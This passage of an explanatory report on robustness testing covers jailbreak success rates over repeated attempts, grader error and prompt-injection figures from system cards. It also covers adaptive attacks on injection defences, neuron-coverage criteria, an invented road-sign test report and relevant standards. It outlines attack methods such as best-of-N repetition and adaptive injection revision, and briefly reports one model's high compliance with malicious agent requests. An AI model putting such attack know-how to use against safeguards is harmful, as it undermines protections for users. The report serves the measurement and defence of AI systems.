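The success rate then levels off at 1 − π, as it did at 10% for the second model in the opening example. An unbreakable request is difficult to distinguish from one that is very hard to break, because both look the same after 100 failed attempts.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than it predicts, while a provider that suspends accounts after repeated attempts could stop the attack early. The fitted α and β apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, language model and grader, so a tester has to estimate them again if any of these changes.

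Both tested models are old and relatively easy to break. If attacks on a newer model succeeded on 0.2% of attempts, 100 attempts at each of 159 requests would produce only about 32 successes, perhaps all on a handful of requests. That would be very little evidence for estimating α.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately. It shows that well-known studies have failed to meet both conditions.

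One of their examples concerns Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples many answers under different settings. Its designers reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older attack, GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation had 392 answers to choose from, and GCG had one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful with probability

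1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The 89% and 31% therefore can't show which attack is better. Counting attempts also doesn't fully measure effort, because GCG ran 500 optimisation steps before producing its single answer. A fair comparison could give both attacks the same number of answers, and should also report computing time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings had made the models more vulnerable, as Generation Exploitation had claimed. They took 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where answers are most random. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, even where the single-attempt rate hardly changed. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success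 in 49 attempts much more likely for those requests.

Repeating a plain request can match much more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts, with a baseline that sent every request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature and reached a success rate of 83%. They used a different grader, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on this model. A new attack that uses many attempts should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

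The choice of requests can also make a rate misleading. The 160 "harmful" requests in this comparison include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. Part of the 83% therefore probably comes from the model correctly answering harmless questions. This affects the comparison between repetition and the other attacks less, because they all used the same requests.

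### HarmBench and grader error

Early jailbreak studies used different requests and scoring methods, so readers could rarely compare their results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tried to fix this with *HarmBench* (2024), a shared set of harmful requests with a common scoring procedure. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 language models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the set includes plain requests, requests with added context, requests about copyright and requests that come with an image. HarmBench also includes a trained grader that agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does. The 159 requests in the best-of-N study come from this benchmark.

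A common procedure matters partly because results depend on answer length, a setting that few readers would think to check. Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured success rate falls as the tested model produces more tokens, the word fragments in which it writes. A tester who cuts answers short can therefore report a higher rate for the same model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues think a plausible cause is that graders make different errors on short and long answers. For example, an answer may begin by agreeing to help and then contain nothing harmful, and a grader that receives only the opening could easily count it as a success.

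Two error rates describe a grader. The true positive rate t is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and the false positive rate f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. If a is the true single-attempt success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The rates below are calculated from their figures.

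| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B seems much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the grader. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not have revealed this, since it is the same for both. A tester who knows t and f for each model can correct the result by solving the formula for a:

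a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For model B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction requires people to label a sample of answers from each model and, when comparing attacks, from each attack, because graders' error rates vary between them. Earlier researchers noticed that two graders often marked a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Some attacks also cause a model to produce nonsense, which graders can mistake for compliance.

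False positives become more serious as attempts increase. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers, and these errors are independent, the measured success rate at 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, the same as for the vulnerable model in the opening example. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it is still 9.5%. A grader that is accurate enough for a single-attempt test may therefore be useless at 1,000 attempts.

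Feng and colleagues count a success whenever the grader reports one, so their S(N) includes these errors. With text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, S(1,000) was 97.6% under HarmBench's grader and 88.0% under the other. HarmBench's grader gave the higher figure for all six pairs of attack and model. Either grader could be the more accurate one. People could read the flagged answer for each request that counts as broken and, if it is harmless, continue with the remaining attempts. This would remove false positives but would not find harmful answers that the grader missed.

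### Figures from developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models have given prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 from February. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column in the table is the ceiling described earlier, which assumes every case is equally vulnerable.

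| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| the same | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% at 200 | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% |
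| Opus 4.8, newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the prompt-injection success rate against Opus 4.6 was 57.1% at 200 attempts on the graphical interface. The same model resisted every attempt in the coding test, so a model's prompt-injection success rate means little without the setting.

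The Opus 4.5 results resemble the second model in the opening example. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest, the success rate would be 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly as reported. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures would predict about 85% at 100 attempts. Three figures are not enough to prove that the remaining cases are unbreakable, and the attempts may not have been independent, but the example shows how inaccurate a forecast can be if it leaves out unbreakable cases.

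The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 probably come from different tests. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests.

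On the newer benchmark, the Opus 5 card also gives figures for competitors at 15 attempts, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan later published its own tracker, an outside check on such comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Differences of a few tenths of a point among the top models are too small to show which is safest, but the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% matters to someone choosing a model.

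The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the same attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. When tested as an agent, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, so a model that resists injections may still comply with a harmful user.

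Some published rates can be mistaken for success rates at N attempts. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% with improved safeguards. This is the share of individual attacks that worked. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher. If all environments were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, it would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

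OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate alone doesn't show how well the model would resist someone who keeps trying. Ten attempts at each request would get 59% of requests through if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, but only 8.5% if the same requests always got through and the others never did.

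### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks cannot measure what happens when an attacker adjusts to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts in the newer injection benchmark. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test with an adaptive attacker, the model failed on 7.03% of single attempts with thinking switched on, and on 2.09% with safeguards. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Adaptive attacks also defeated most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025).

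Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used both kinds of test on PIPETTE, a method for training agents to resist prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that ready-made attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept revising their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which is only four tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model, so the 10% is a rate for known weak spots, not an estimate for ordinary use.

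Counting attempts can overstate how thoroughly an attacker has searched. The same researchers compared two automated attack tools on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but many were the same technique in different words. The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested it against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other on 11. A gap of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Two hundred rewordings of one idea may therefore test a model less thoroughly than 20 different ideas, so a tester should record how many distinct techniques the attacker tried.

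A low attack success rate can also come from a defence that prevents the agent from doing its job. Help Net Security describes one attack where PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents, blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE. But the agent protected by PromptGuard completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time, because the discarded documents also contained information it needed. With no attack, one small model completed 61.86% of tasks before PIPETTE training and 64.95% after.

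## Coverage: the neuron coverage experiments and what a report should state

Counting attempts, or even distinct techniques, does not show a tester what is still untested. Software engineers have the same problem and use code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run, so low coverage clearly shows that tests are missing. In 2017, researchers proposed an equivalent for neural networks that counts neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines, layer by layer, into a decision.

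### Counting active neurons

Code coverage itself is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed to measure neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

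The tester chooses the threshold t. (The formula printed in the paper requires an output above t for every input, but the text and the algorithm count a neuron as soon as one input activates it.)

Suppose a network has six neurons, and two test inputs produce these outputs:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Input B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

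A coverage figure can't be interpreted without its threshold, t. With t = 0, input A activates four neurons, which is 67% coverage. Input B adds neuron 4 and raises coverage to 83%. With t = 0.5, the same two inputs cover only neurons 1, 3 and 6, or 50%, and with t = 0.75 they cover 33%.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria finer than neuron coverage. Several use the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data.

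| DeepGauge criterion | What the tests should reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range |
| neuron boundary coverage | outputs below or above the training range |
| strong neuron activation coverage | outputs above the training range |
| top-k neuron coverage | every neuron, as one of the k most active in its layer |
| top-k neuron patterns | different combinations of most active neurons across the layers |

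If neuron 1 has a training range of 0 to 1 and k is 5, its outputs of 0.9 and 0.25 fall into two of the five sections, so its k-multisection coverage is 40%.

DeepXplore also uses coverage to generate tests. It starts with an input that several networks all assign to the same class c. It then picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated, and changes the input in small steps to increase

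[sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, and f_n(x) is the neuron's output. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the others, the last term activates the neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the new inputs don't need labels. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way. One driving network correctly turned left on an image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

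These errors are weak evidence for neuron coverage, because the search looks for disagreement directly and might have found just as many without the coverage term. In 2019, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* raised this objection to the whole approach, arguing that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples.

Pei and colleagues' own example also shows a weakness in the analogy with code. They imagine a network that has one neuron for detecting noses and another for detecting red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Photographs of an ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons, so a test suite could fully cover these neurons without including a red nose. Even if neurons could only be on or off, six would have 64 possible combinations of states, and a hundred would have more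 than 10³⁰.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

If neuron coverage measures the quality of a test suite, suites with higher coverage should reveal more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack that raises coverage by rewarding more even activity across the neurons in a layer. By varying this term and the other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. They used the suites to test eight networks, each of which classified digits, classified CIFAR-10 photographs or steered a car.

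The researchers measured coverage at thresholds from 0 to 0.75 and compared it with three properties of each suite. Each comparison gave 64 results.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| share of attacks that succeeded | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| how natural the images were | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

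Test suites with more coverage were usually worse. A likely reason is that the attack and the coverage term share one perturbation budget, so a change that activates an extra neuron may use up some of the budget that the attack needed to cause an error. The PGD budgets were also large, from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, that is about three to ten times the customary 8/255, and undefended networks probably fail so often at such budgets that extra coverage can do little to help.

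The experiment is therefore good evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage, but weaker evidence about suites that have high coverage for some other reason, such as a wide range of photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless.

*Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023) measured this competition more directly. PGD reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 82% to 13%. With a heavily weighted coverage term added to the attack, accuracy was 79%, so the attack was almost harmless.

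Piat and colleagues also tried coverage as a defence, by training networks to use each neuron's whole range. This raised accuracy under PGD from 13% to 28%, but ordinary PGD training reached 71%, and adding the coverage term to PGD training lowered that to 34%. They do not give the value of ε, so these figures can be compared only with one another.

### Does higher coverage go with robustness?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared whole models. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods, including FGSM. They then retrained each classifier three times, adding the altered images from a different attack each time, which gave them 100 models in total. The study took more than 6,100 GPU-hours.

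Dong and colleagues measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, a statistical estimate of how large a change an image can withstand. They compared it with coverage using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is −0.2 if coverage and robustness rank 40% of the pairs in the same order and 60% in the opposite order. Dong and colleagues found τ values between −0.16 and −0.29 for neuron coverage and the CLEVER score. Of the coverage criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

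In this comparison, every model for a dataset was tested on the same images, so differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. If many of a network's neurons rarely activate, its coverage will be low however good the test suite is. The negative values therefore don't mean that thorough testing makes a model fragile.

Dong and colleagues retrained models on the altered images and compared the coverage those images added with the change in robustness. They found no significant correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, where it was negative. These results don't support the hope of some developers that inputs which raise coverage also make good training data.

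### Criteria for layers and distributions

Later researchers tried to improve the criteria. Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019, which measures how far the network's internal response to a test input is from its responses to the training data. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced neural coverage (NLC), which considers all the neurons in a layer together and needs no threshold. For a layer with m neurons,

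NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × sum of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)| over all pairs i and j

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two neurons' outputs vary together. For a neuron paired with itself, it is the variance, or how widely the neuron's outputs are spread. The network's NLC is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than earlier criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when someone adds tests, which code coverage never does. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to

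(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

although the larger suite contains everything in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the order of the tests matters. If +5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, and for one network the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest.

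NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use a score to decide when to stop testing. Summing the score across layers also obscures what most layers contribute, because the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival method, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their main objection. The critics also question the experiments that favoured NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of slightly altered images, all still classified correctly, must be a weaker test than the original images. Kim and colleagues tried both sets on 101 deliberately faulty copies of a network. The original images exposed 44 of the copies and the altered images exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered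 images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

### Language models in 2026

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) studies these criteria on language models. Adding adversarial inputs to a test suite usually raises coverage, but adding any new inputs might do the same. The study's design separates these two effects, which earlier studies often mixed up.

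For the classification tasks, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. The "noise" versions had small changes that left the model's answer the same, while the adversarial versions had similar changes that made the answer wrong. A criterion that detects errors should rise much more with the adversarial texts. These are the average changes for models that, like most chatbots, generate text one word fragment at a time:

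| Criterion | Change after adding noise | Change after adding adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | +0.038 | +0.042 |
| neuron boundary coverage | +0.216 | +0.221 |
| causal coverage | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 |

Neuron boundary coverage rose by 22 percentage points with adversarial texts, but the noise column shows that nearly all of that rise came from adding new texts of any kind. Across all the criteria and models, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at only 0.32%. NLC fell in both cases, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' objection.

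Causal coverage, which looks for unusual relationships between neurons, responded more to errors than to noise in all three types of language model. The differences were statistically significant, but they were much smaller in the two types not shown in the table.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage rose as expected with more varied texts in 26 of 33 comparisons, and with more evenly represented classes in 30 of 33. When Ren and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide test generation, they produced slightly more adversarial texts (their paper gives the gain as 3.35% in one place and 4.56% in another).

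Neuron coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a suite is repetitive, provided the threshold is high enough. With t = 0.25, the original texts alone gave BERT 100% coverage. Calculating coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which customers lack for most commercial models. Even from a reliable score, a developer could not tell whether anyone had tested the model in fog.

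### A coverage report for a road-sign classifier

To show what is untested, a report has to list kinds of input rather than neurons. The following example and its results are invented. A company has built a classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera. Before testing, the company decides that accuracy must be at least 90% under fog and rotation and at least 50% under deliberate attacks.

Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 images. "Tested" means the result met the requirement after allowing for sampling error, and "failed" means it did not.

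| Kind of change | Budget | Daylight | Night | Temporary roadwork signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fog, chosen at random | severities 1 to 3 | tested, 96% | tested, 93% | not tested |
| fog, chosen at random | severities 4 and 5 | tested, 92% | failed, 81% | not tested |
| rotation, worst angle found | up to 15° | tested, 94% | tested, 93% | not tested |
| pixel changes, worst found | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | tested, 66% | failed, 52% | not tested |
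| pixel changes, worst found | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | failed, 48% | not tested | not tested |
| stickers, worst position found | 5% of the sign's area | failed, 31% | not tested | not tested |
| stickers in fog | both limits together | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The company has results for only ten of the 21 cells. It could truthfully report their average accuracy, about 75%, but readers would not learn from that number that the classifier misreads most signs with stickers, or that nobody has tested it on roadwork signs. The share of filled cells would also be a poor summary, because splitting mild fog into three rows would raise it without any new tests. Choosing a low threshold inflates neuron coverage in much the same way.

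The company should take the rows and columns from the intended use and the threat model, and write them down before testing. Otherwise it could leave out an awkward row and the table would still look complete. This table, for example, has no row for dirt on the lens, and a reader who knows about cars should ask why.

#### Accuracy and attack settings

The report should also give accuracy on unaltered images, here 97.5% in daylight and 95.1% at night. The company has no labelled photographs of roadwork signs, so it does not know even this baseline accuracy for that column.

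The table, like Robustness Gym's report, has too little room for attack settings, so these need a separate table. The second table should include evidence that each search had converged, meaning that more searching would barely change the result.

| Test, daylight images | Search | Evidence of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| pixel changes, 8/255 | white-box, 400 gradient steps from each of five starts, then a gradient-free attack | 48.1% after 200 steps, 48.0% after 400; the gradient-free attack fooled the model on no further images |
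| rotation | every whole degree from −15 to 15 | half-degree steps caused two more errors |
| stickers | black-box, 1,000 positions and patterns per image | 38% after 500 tries, 31% after 1,000, so the search had not converged |
| fog | one random version per image | none needed, because there is no search |

The sticker search stopped too early, but "failed" is still the right label because more searching could only lower the 31% accuracy. If accuracy had been 60% after an equally short search, the company could not have claimed a pass.

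The report also needs to state worst-case accuracy, which, as in AutoAttack, counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. In daylight, 480 images survived the pixel attack at 8/255 and 310 survived the sticker attack. If only 220 survived both, robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose either method is at most 22%, well below either figure in the table.

A report should give a small group its own row if errors on that group are dangerous. If 40 of the 1,000 daylight images show stop signs and the classifier gets ten of them right under the sticker attack, its accuracy on stop signs is 25%. With so few images, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%, so the company should collect more photographs of stop signs.

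### Sampling error and the rule of three

A test uses a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For a measured accuracy p on n independently chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 48% result on 1,000 images, this is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/1,000) = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points, which gives an interval from 45% to 51%. If the company repeated the whole test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the accuracy that the same attack leaves on all images of that kind.

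The margin also explains why the night-time result of 52% fails the 50% requirement. Its interval starts at about 49%, so the true figure could be below 50%. If accuracy stayed at 52%, the company would need about 2,400 images to raise the lower end to 50%. Halving a margin takes four times as many images.

This formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose the company also photographs 300 different stop signs in random weather and the classifier reads all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

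(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/300 = 1%

By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 correct readings in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a driver who passes 2,000 stop signs a year could expect 20 misread signs. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 trials without a failure.

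Both calculations assume independent trials. If the 300 photographs showed only ten signs, 30 times each, and success depended almost entirely on the sign, the company would have only about ten independent trials. The upper limit would then be 26% instead of 1%.

#### Attacks that nobody tried

Neither calculation accounts for attacks outside the test. The interval from 45% to 51% describes how the result might change with other images and the same attack. Testing a million images would shrink the margin to 0.1 points, but a better attack might still reduce accuracy to 20%.

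Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the company has good evidence that robust accuracy at 8/255 in daylight is at most about 51%. This test provides no evidence that robust accuracy is at least 45%.

The 1% limit from the stop signs likewise applies only to conditions drawn at random in the way the company drew them. An attacker chooses the conditions, and may be able to make the classifier misread all 300 signs with the right sticker. More random trials would lower the 1% limit without making such an attack any less likely to work.

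### What laws and standards ask for

Official texts give companies few numbers to use as attack budgets or pass marks. The most important legal text in Europe is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU product-safety law.

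According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Developers must also protect the system against attacks, including adversarial examples, with measures suited to its risks and context. Article 15 does not set a norm, a value of ε, a minimum search effort or a pass mark. If the invented classifier counted as high-risk, its developer could not tell from the article whether 48% at 8/255 was appropriate.

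Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since a limit that suits road signs would make no sense for a system that sorts job applications. Under the article's second paragraph, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis, partly to inform this work and the standards and guidelines that will accompany it.

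In the meantime, appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* page directs developers to existing documents, including ISO/IEC TS 4213, which gives an overview of statistical metrics for classifiers, and ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks.

ISO/IEC 24029 comes closest to prescribing a test. Its draft third part, discussed in the opening section, would give the company a metric for its pixel attacks and a good reason to fill in the column for roadwork signs. But the company could also follow the draft while replacing its 400-step search with a single step of FGSM, and report a much higher robustness figure.

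NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks. It helps a company describe its threat model in terms other people will understand, but it does not set an attack budget or a pass mark.

| Text | Metric | Perturbation budget | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | developer declares accuracy metrics; no robustness metric set | left open | left open |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | misclassifications at a fixed maximum perturbation | tester must fix a maximum | suitable attacks named, no minimum effort |
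| NIST AI 100-2 | none set | none set | none set |

A developer can therefore follow all three texts and still publish a robustness figure from which readers can learn very little. Buyers and regulators who want better evidence will have to ask for it, and they could start by requesting the attack settings and a list of untested conditions.
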